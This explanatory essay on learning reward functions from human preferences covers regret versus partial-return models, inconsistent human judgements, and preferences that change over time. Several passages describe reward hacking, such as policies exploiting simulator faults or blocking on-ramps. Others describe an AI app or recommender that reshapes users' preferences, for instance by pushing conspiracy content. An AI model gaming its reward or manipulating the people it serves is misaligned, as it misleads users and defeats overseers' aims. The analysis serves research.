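The regret model comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). One example in the paper compares two segments of a fast car driving near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the segment ends before it crashes. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because it doesn't include the crash, while the scrape lowers the second segment's return. Most people would presumably choose the second.

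Knox and colleagues also prove that choices based on regret contain enough information to identify the optimal policies. An optimal segment has zero regret, and every other segment has more. If a person compares every possible pair often enough, her choices rank all the segments, with exactly the optimal ones at the top. The top segments show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces all her choices must put the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal policies as her own.

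Partial return carries no such guarantee, and they give three cases where it fails.

The first case is a person who never makes random errors. She compares a safe option worth 0 with each outcome of an even gamble, a prize and a loss of 10. She prefers the prize to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10, so these choices don't show whether she should take it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure avoids this problem by including the gamble itself among the choices.

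The second case arises when a task can end early. If we add 2 to the reward for every step in the van's grid, segments A and B both gain 6, and the predicted choice between any two segments of equal length stays the same. But each move now earns +1, so the van does better by driving around forever than by reaching the goal.

The third is about segments of a single step, where the discount factor has no effect on partial return, so a patient person and an impatient one with the same rewards would make the same choices. This matters for language models because their developers usually treat each response as a one-step segment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the differences between the preference models largely disappear for such segments, so the choice of preference model matters most for longer segments.

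The guarantee for regret has a limit too, because it covers only the environment in which the person made her choices. For example, walking from home has a regret of 1 under both the commuter's true reward function and the altered one that failed when the park closed, so choices by regret could never tell the two functions apart. Choices by partial return easily would, since the true function gives the walk a slightly lower partial return than the bus and the altered one gives it a much higher one. If people chose by partial return, their choices would therefore be more useful in a new environment.

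To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online, taught them the van's rewards in dollars, and had them practise driving it. After excluding those who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 under the regret model and 0.62 under partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice a person made, and partial return about 54 per cent. The regret model describes people better, but neither model predicts a single choice well.

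The difference was larger in the resulting behaviour. With fewer than about 100 choices, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help partial return, including pairs in which one segment ended early. Without these pairs, partial return led to worse driving than random moves.

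The researchers had taught the subjects their reward function only a few minutes earlier. The study is therefore good evidence of how people turn a known reward function into choices, but it doesn't show whether they do the same with their own wants. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best move when they see it, which is doubtful for any task they couldn't do themselves.

Researchers still have not settled on a preference model. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) accepts that regret identifies rewards better than partial return. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two that accounts for what is likely to follow a segment without making all of the regret model's assumptions.

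### Choices that mix goals with beliefs

A person who judges segments by regret has to know what would happen after each one. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, so she chooses a segment that heads left. If a program assumes that she chooses by regret and uses the real grid to interpret her choice, it can fit that choice only by putting a large reward on the left. Her false belief about the grid is then treated as something she wants, and the robot ends up pushing against a wall.

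They suggest a different score, the *bootstrapped return*:

Σ r + V(last state),

where V is the person's own estimate of the return to come, right or wrong. The program fits r and V as two separate functions. If two segments end in the same state, V cancels out and her choice depends only on the rewards. Pairs that end in different states then show what she expects from each state.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this can recover what she wants even when her beliefs are false. The proof takes as axioms that some reward function represents her preferences over endless courses of events, and that she compares segments by imagining that both continue according to the same picture of the world. The model also works for a person who judges by partial return, since V can be zero everywhere. But if she judges by regret and has false beliefs, it fails like the others.

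They tested the idea with two simulated people who wanted a robot to go to one corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom thought the robot could pass through walls. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from both. When the segments in a pair ended in different squares, the program needed roughly 15,000 choices from each person to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. It needed fewer when both segments ended in the same square. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumed, but real people may be unsure how the world works instead of holding one fixed belief.

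### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer. They used the van's grid again and taught everyone its rewards, so that any change in the answers would come from how people used the rewards. They tested three interventions.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return and 43 others saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the number. A control group of 42 saw only the segments. Researchers couldn't show these numbers in practice, because calculating either one requires the reward function they are trying to find.

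The second trained subjects to calculate one of the two scores, with ten people in each group. They saw a worked example and practised on 12 pairs with feedback before making 50 choices. The third changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered a question about immediate outcomes, and the regret group answered one about good decision-making.

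The table gives the share of choices that matched the target model, ignoring random variation.

| Intervention | Target | Control group | Influenced group | Significant shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Display the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
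| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

In a follow-up to the training experiment, again with ten people per group, subjects trained on the van, then learned about a spaceship with different rewards and made their choices there. Training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and the subjects trained in it found it harder to stay focused. But those subjects rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on average, where 7 means very difficult. Another likely reason is that the control group already agreed with regret on 73 per cent of choices, which left less room for improvement.

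Rewording the question could also have unintended effects. In a version of the grid with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to move their choices towards change in expected return. Their choices did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly towards regret.

These results come from few people. The tests treat each choice as a separate observation, but in the training experiment each group's almost 500 choices came from only ten people. The researchers discarded the data of 19 of the 49 participants for poor understanding or inattention: nine from the control group, nine from the group trained in partial return and only one from the group trained in regret. The people who remained may therefore not be comparable across groups. The trained groups also answered a different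 question from the control group, about the score they had learned to calculate, so some of the effect may come from the question and not the training.

Better agreement with the model did not always lead to a better reward function. People trained in partial return matched that model much more often than the control group, yet the reward functions learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. The likely cause is the problem with tasks that end early. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial choices between a segment that reached the goal early and one that didn't. In the new task, training in regret led to better driving more often, even though it hadn't measurably changed how well people matched that model.

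### Is a trained answer a better measurement?

There is a good case for training. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is vague, since it might refer to what has happened so far, the prospects at the end or the driver's skill. People who read it differently will give different answers even if they want the same thing. Survey researchers reword vague questions for this reason, and this isn't considered inventing the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work in which people changed their judgements because they knew a system would learn from them, so there may be no neutral way to ask.

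But the experiments could hold the reward function fixed only because the researchers had supplied it. Someone judging segments by regret under her own reward function has to know how much every outcome matters to her and what the best continuation would be. If she could work that out reliably, she could tell the researcher her reward function directly. Training people how to choose also makes a model's fit to their choices less informative. Suppose researchers trained people always to choose the segment with more coins. A model in which only coins matter would then predict every choice, but because of the training, this would be little evidence of what anyone wanted.

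Subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those trained in regret gave an average of 6.3 and those trained in partial return gave 4.2, so the second group followed a rule that they often thought was wrong. Training therefore improves the measurement when it clarifies a question that the person can answer from her own wants. When she applies a rule against her own judgement, her choices are evidence about the rule rather than about her wants. No wording of the question can help if she has no settled view to report.

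### Close calls and hidden differences

Even with the right preference model, a choice depends on what a person notices. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the usual rule with

log(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward she would see after considering everything relevant, β measures how much attention she gives that difference, and η is an influence on her choice unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of picking the longer answer.

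Suppose η is zero and she chooses A six times in ten, which makes the left-hand side about 0.4. The answers' rewards may differ by 0.4 with her full attention on the difference (β = 1), or by 4 with an error so well hidden that β is only 0.1. The standard method gives a small difference in reward in both cases. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and notes that the second kind matters most when a system's mistakes are difficult to spot. The number of choices needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β², so reducing β to a tenth requires about 100 times as many choices.

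If β were the same for every pair, it would only change the scale of the fitted rewards. When β varies between pairs, the fit can rank answers wrongly. In an example of Xing's, A is better than B and B is better than C. If she compares each pair 100 times, she might choose A over B 60 times, A over C 60 times, and B over C 88 times, because C's faults are obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. The majority of her choices is right for every pair. But when all pairs appear equally often, the standard fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first, with 128 wins to A's 120.

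More choices of the same kind can't correct this, because for any reward function and any levels of attention, some values of η reproduce all the data. The problem resembles that of separating a planner from a reward function, with attention and habit in place of the planner. Xing suggests using other signals, such as how long people take to answer and where they look.

Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models' answers, and found cycles that were larger than chance would explain and that no single set of scores can reproduce. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce them. Because the votes came from many people, they are weak evidence about attention in any one person.

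### Why a good fit can lead to bad behaviour

A policy can turn out badly even if the preference model is right, people answer attentively, and the fitted reward function predicts new choices well. This is because the loss used to fit the reward function averages over the segments people saw, while policy training searches for whatever the reward function scores highest.

Suppose one pair in 1,000 shows the van exploiting a fault in the simulator. The person chooses the other trajectory, but r̂ rates the exploit so highly that it gives that choice a probability of only 0.01. The loss for that pair is then 4.6, which adds less than 0.005 to the average loss, too little for anyone to notice. But a policy that maximises r̂ will exploit the fault as often as it can.

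In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently small error on the data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, a reward function with that error can still produce a policy with high regret under some realistic distributions of data. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as is common for language models.

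Best-of-N optimises a fitted reward without further training. A language model writes N answers, and a program returns the one with the highest fitted reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) compares the fitted reward's error on the model's ordinary answers with the true reward lost through selection. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but has a higher fitted reward than all the good ones. A user who gets a single answer will see a bad one 0.1 per cent of the time, but a user who gets the one with the highest fitted reward out of 1,000 will see a bad one about 63 per cent of the time, even though the reward function and its average error are the same.

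During training, a policy's outputs gradually drift away from those on which the reward function was fitted, as *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states and proves that this lowers an upper bound on the error, though the error itself could stay the same. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a more general negative result for rewards that only mark answers as good or bad. It constructs a case in which every method fails if it first learns such a reward and then uses it to pick an answer. Whether a reward with finer gradations would avoid the problem is still open.

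In these examples, the fitted reward was wrong somewhere the data hardly covered. With the wrong preference model, a perfect fit to unlimited data can be just as harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider a person who judges by bootstrapped return and a program that assumes she judges by partial return. If she compares single steps from the same state, the fitted reward for each state equals that state's value plus a constant. This reward reproduces her choice probabilities exactly, but it rewards states for what they lead to, as the programmer did by rewarding waiting at bus stops.

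Marklund and colleagues describe a system that spends a long time in a neutral state before it can move to an unpleasant one, worth −1, and from there to a large prize. After the prize, it has to wait again. The unpleasant state has a high value because the prize is one step away, so its fitted reward is high. The system can also stay in the unpleasant state, and under the fitted reward staying is the best policy. It then earns a true reward of −1 on every step, which is the worst possible result. They prove that mixing even a little value into the reward is enough to cause this if the prize is large and the wait is long.

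Errors in the preference model can also be harmless. If a person judges by regret and the program assumes partial return, a sufficiently flexible r̂ will score each action by how far it falls short of the best one. Maximising that score gives the best actions, at least in the same environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this may explain why learning with partial return worked well on the choices of people trained to judge by regret. The van's program got coins wrong partly because its reward function was not that flexible and could only count moves, coins and arrivals.

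An obvious response to the gap between error and regret is to collect choices about the behaviour that optimisation produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward function. For example, the function might reward the average speed of traffic, which leads cars to block a motorway's on-ramps. The method trains a policy on this function, collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a safe reference policy, and learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. It then repeats these steps. Comparing whole trajectories instead of segments reduces the dependence on a preference model, because little or nothing happens after a trajectory ends.

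On a set of tasks known for such failures, the method did at least as well as learning a reward function from scratch, with far fewer comparisons. But a program supplied the preferences by applying the Boltzmann rule to a known reward function. A real person would have to watch each trajectory to the end and notice what was wrong with it.

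## Do people have a stable reward function to be found?

The methods described so far all assume that a person has a reward function before a researcher starts asking or watching. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. If people construct their answers when asked, partly from the wording of the question and the options offered, then asking creates some of the preferences that researchers record.

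Suppose the commuter says on Monday that she would pay $12 to save 25 minutes, and on Thursday that she wouldn't. She may have a settled exchange rate between money and time and have misjudged it on one of the two days. Such errors are *noise*, and they average out over enough answers. Or something irrelevant, such as a headline about rising fares, may have pushed her answer in a predictable direction. That is *bias*, and a researcher who knew its size could correct for it. But she may never have had an exchange rate, in which case there is no true value to recover by averaging or correcting her answers. Researchers can't fully separate these cases by observing behaviour, for the same reason that they can't separate a reward function from a planner, but experiments can make some of them implausible.

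### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) looked for bets that people would rank differently depending on how they were asked. One pair was a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

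In the first experiment, 173 students saw 12 such pairs and picked the bet they would rather play from each. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If one utility function produced both kinds of answer, the bet a student chose would also get the higher price. Lichtenstein and Slovic report the results for six pairs with no bets in common. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a *preference reversal*. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare.

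Noise alone can't explain this. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Whatever those rates are, the pattern of answers determines p(1 − p). For the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.295, but it can't be more than 0.25. The model comes closest when p is ½, and then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but they made up 42.5 and 3.1 per cent of all answers. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

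Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, students' prices depended on the size of the possible win but not the possible loss, while their choices depended on the loss but not the win.

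The reversals therefore show bias, but not whether the prices or the choices are biased. Either could be, since in the first experiment the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payoff, and in the second they chose with no apparent regard for how much more the long shot could pay. A system that learned from the prices and one that learned from the choices could each fit its data well, but they would recommend different bets.

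In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least once. When an experimenter pointed out the inconsistency, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing how a money pump could take their winnings. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. No single utility function can represent someone who stands by both. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

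### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether a number with no connection to a product could change what people would pay for it. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They could end up buying one of the products, so careless answers could cost them money.

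Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $55.64 on average for the keyboard, while students in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. For a bottle of ordinary wine, the averages were $27.91 and $8.64. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. Suppose a student's digits are 25 and any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine seems reasonable to her. She might agree to pay $25. If someone then asks about the better wine, she will name a higher figure because she remembers her first answer. Her answers fit together as if they came from a reward function, but different digits would have led to a different reward function. Consistency within one session is therefore weak evidence that a person had a reward function before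 the session.

Lack of information about the products doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound and considered whether they would hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. The 10-cent group went on to demand about 40 cents on average to hear such sounds, and the 50-cent group demanded about 60, even though everyone knew what the sound was like.

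Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The research blog Data Colada defends the original work, partly because one of its writers successfully repeats the social security experiment with students every year. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports the largest test of anchoring on a plainly random number. In that experiment, 316 people rolled a die to produce a price, decided whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then stated their lowest selling price. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily explain.

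Ioannidis and colleagues also compared their results with those of 18 earlier studies. Numbers that people could take as a hint about the price shifted their valuations, especially of unfamiliar goods. Openly random numbers had no effect. In one earlier study, about a third of the subjects thought their social security digits were informative.

This makes the anchoring of prices look more like a mistaken inference than proof that people have no preferences. A hint about the shop price is relevant to someone who could buy the keyboard elsewhere, since she shouldn't pay more than the shop charges, however much she likes it. But an annoying sound has no shop price, and someone who already knew what a minute of it was worth to her wouldn't need a hint. The experiments are consistent with people having a firm ranking but only a rough idea of the exchange rate with money. This is a problem for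 reward learning, because the weights a system needs are exchange rates.

### Answers from people with no view

Survey researchers use the term *non-attitude* for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but gives one anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Answers also shift a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

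*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the ratings and choices that developers use to train language models. It divides people's answers into four types: non-attitudes, preferences people construct on the spot, failures of the questionnaire, and genuine preferences. A genuine preference should stay the same over time and under different wordings, and should predict what the person does.

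In two public datasets, people rated AI answers or the harmfulness of requests on a scale of about 100 points. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

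The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had given contradictory ratings to an identical exchange. They judged 25 of these, or 57 per cent, to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These figures cover only the contradictions, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers classified the cases largely by content. They counted a contradiction as a non-attitude if the exchange gave nobody a plausible reason to prefer anything, and as a constructed preference if several standards could apply, as with a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. This is sensible, but it depends on the researchers' judgement about what people can have views on. The person who rated the greeting might have been bored, or have used the scale differently each time.

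Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, and leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetrical noise. Some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

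They think people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other, so they don't dismiss all such data. They are concerned about questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. Consistency isn't enough either, because one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a consistency test while answering different questions.

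### Asking the same question again

The most direct way to check whether a person's preferences are stable is to repeat a question after a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI answers that draw on users' personal information, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices.

Two studies used moral questions instead. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did the same with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Both teams mixed the repeated cases with many others and changed the order of the details, so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

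| Study | Type of question | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI answers, strong first preference | 74% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI answers, slight first preference | 59% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidneys, nearly everyone agrees | 99% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidneys, people disagree | 86–88% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidneys, easy and hard cases | 80–94% |

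The figures for AI answers come from only 75 comparisons and measure how often someone preferred the same answer both times. The kidney figures measure how often people gave their own most frequent answer. That share can't fall below 50 per cent, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent. Someone who scores 86 per cent would give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the figure for strong preferences between AI answers.

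Noise would produce most of this pattern. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person with a fixed reward function answers less consistently the closer two options are in reward, and people in both kidney studies were less stable on cases they found harder. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that two sessions' models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. If each answer were a fixed preference plus independent noise, the time between sessions would make no difference. Some participants had started to use fewer of the patients' characteristics, so the rule behind their answers had changed within two weeks.

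Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone else changes their choice. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People did not object to 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after a swap praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

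This effect, known as *choice blindness*, gives more reason to doubt people's explanations than their choices. People made their choices before the swap and didn't get to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show that those choices were arbitrary. Some of their explanations also matched the answer they had originally chosen. But a person who can readily justify an answer she rejected may also invent reasons when an analyst asks why she wants a short journey.

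### Options that a person cannot rank

Some people waver because they can't rank the options at all. Completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, rules this out.

Suppose a woman has two job offers. One is near her parents and fairly dull, and the other is interesting and far away. On a scale of 0 to 10, the near job scores 10 for closeness and 4 for interest, and the distant job scores 4 and 10. She thinks closeness deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, but has no view on where in that range. At 40 per cent, the near job gets 6.4 and the distant one 7.6. At 60 per cent, the scores are reversed. Her preferences are *incomplete*, and we can describe them with a set of reward functions. She prefers one job to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher.

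Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, any improvement to the near job would make her prefer it. Suppose its employer offers a better office, worth half a point. The near job then scores 6.9 against the other's 7.6 at a weight of 40 per cent, and 8.1 against 6.4 at 60 per cent, so she still can't rank them. A system that needs a single reward function might reasonably pick the middle weight, 50 per cent. It would score both original jobs at 7 and the improved near job at 7.5, and advise her to take the near one. That recommendation comes from the choice of the middle weight, not from anything she believes about the jobs.

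Most preference data come from people who had to pick one of two options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the system that learns from her. She may pick at random, and so reverse her choice when the same options come up again. In their model, this can give a machine less reason to let her overrule it, if the machine is confident about what she wants and regards her as unreliable. They propose systems that can represent incomplete preferences instead of ranking every pair.

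A person may split her choices evenly either because she finds two options equally good or because she can't compare them, and repeating the question wouldn't show which. Improving one option slightly is a better test. If she then chooses it nearly every time, she was probably close to indifferent before, but if she keeps wavering, she may have no ranking to report. The hard kidney cases, which set several advantages of one patient against several of the other, could involve either, and we can't tell which from the retest figures.

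### Behaviour without a stored utility

Incomplete preferences can still be represented by a set of reward functions. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose an account of behaviour that needs no reward function. In standard models of rational choice, a person lists her options, works out their consequences and picks the one with the highest expected utility. The modeller has to supply the utilities. In their theory, she acts by *predictive pattern completion*, much as a language model continues a text. She has absorbed a culture's habits and rules, and in each situation she does what answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

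The woman in the canteen might take cake at a colleague's birthday and salad with her running club. A standard model would represent her as having a taste for cake, a taste for health and a dislike of standing out, with weights fitted to her choices. Leibo and colleagues would explain both choices by what people like her do on such occasions. Some of the norms she follows are *explicit*, such as a rule against refusing birthday cake, which she could state. Others are *implicit*, such as how far to stand from the person ahead in the queue, and she follows them without thinking. A researcher's question about her preferences would create another situation with its own norms, so she might say what a person like her tells a researcher.

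The theory explains well why people behave differently depending on their company and role. It also treats tastes as learned from one's surroundings, whereas standard models usually take them as given. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour and that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts. Their main argument against those theories is that pattern completion is simpler. This is debatable, because the theory replaces a utility function with a network that has learned a whole culture and could produce almost any behaviour. In this respect the theory resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent pair, which reproduces a person's policy without using her reward function.

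Even if the theory is correct, a reward function may still be useful as a summary of preferences, which is all economists mean by it. Someone who completes patterns could still rank options in a stable way, and a system could learn that ranking. The theory is a problem for reward learning when a person's ranking depends on the situation, because she then has no deeper ranking to settle which situation brings out what she really wants.

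### Can experience or calculation reveal the true preferences?

Many economists accept that people's first answers are unreliable but think that practice and feedback reveal preferences they already had. Charles Plott called this the *discovered preference hypothesis* in the 1990s. The gamblers who corrected themselves once they saw the inconsistency fit the hypothesis, although the experimenter had been pressing them to change.

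Trading also changes people's valuations. In the experiment by Ioannidis and colleagues, 316 people stated their selling price for the wine, bought and sold bottles in small markets, then named a price again. Their prices differed from their group's average by a mean of €2.06 before trading and €1.64 afterwards. Because they moved towards the other traders' prices, they may have been conforming, or using those prices to guess what the wine cost in a shop. They may also have been discovering what the wine was worth to them, but people who discover their own tastes have no obvious reason to converge. And Ariely and colleagues found that hearing the unpleasant sound repeatedly didn't weaken the influence of the first number.

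Where experience doesn't help, economists have tried to remove the errors by calculation, which critics call *preference purification*. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed correcting people's answers to standard gambles for known distortions, such as the tendency to give high probabilities less weight than they should. By a typical estimate, people treat a 90 per cent chance as if it had a weight of about 0.71. The correction would lower the utility of the commuter's 30-minute journey from the 0.9 given by a standard gamble to about 0.71. Her apparent dislike of risking a late arrival would disappear from her reward function, on the assumption that it was an error and not part of what she wanted.

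In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes. There is little psychological evidence that such an agent exists, and removing every error of reasoning would not necessarily leave one consistent set of preferences.

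For example, suppose the woman in the canteen takes whichever dish is at the front of the counter. Economists who want to purify her choice would ask what she would take with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. But seeing a dish first may simply make her want it more. She could know everything about the cake and the salad, reason flawlessly, and still want different things on different days. An economist could decide to count only the choices she makes the evening before. That might be wise, but the economist would be making a normative assumption about which of her wants should take priority, not correcting an error.

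The objection is much weaker where people give the same answer however someone asks. Nearly everyone was consistent about the easy kidney cases, and the students preferred the keyboard to the trackball whatever their digits were. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have built a theory on such consistency. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available, leaving aside situations the analyst has good reason to exclude. This avoids inventing an inner agent, but it often leaves options unranked. If choosing and pricing both count as valid ways of asking, the theory doesn't rank the safe bet and the long shot for someone who reversed her preference, and a system that has to pick one for her must do so on some other basis.

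## Which reward function counts when a person changes?

Rewording a question can briefly change someone's answer, but people also change in lasting ways. Suppose the woman in the canteen tells her lunch app in January to order salad and to refuse any later request for cake. In March she asks for cake, and means it. Even if the app had her exact reward function for each month, the two functions would rank salad and cake differently for that day's lunch.

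The app may also have helped change her mind. If its developers trained it to keep her as satisfied as possible over the year, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat salad. By March she is content, but in January she would have been appalled at the prospect of changing in this way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar story to ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when they change over time and the system can influence them.

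### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll and colleagues add one element to the Markov decision process. The letter θ stands for the person's "cognitive state", which includes whatever affects how she scores events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition probabilities become

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change the person as well as the world. They call this a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. Each reward function scores every step, including steps at which the person would have a different one, much as a sober man can have views about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

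A policy is optimal for a given θ if it has the highest expected return when we score every step with R_θ. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his ordinary self at the next step. His scores are:

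| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted | −100 | 100 |

Bob currently wants the system never to show him this content, even if he later comes to believe it. If he were converted, he would want the system always to show it, even if he later lost his new beliefs. No policy is optimal under both reward functions, so the process is normatively ambiguous, even though we know exactly what Bob wants at each moment.

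Even if we treat θ as part of the ordinary state and use a single reward function that depends on it, someone must still decide how to score the step that converts Bob. He gives it −100 beforehand and 100 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring whole trajectories can be rewritten as an ordinary reward function if the state includes the full history, but someone must first choose how to score the trajectories.

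### Adding up satisfaction moment by moment

A natural choice is to score each step by the reward function the person has at that step, and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H. Showing him the content at every step earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30), and the gap grows with every further step.

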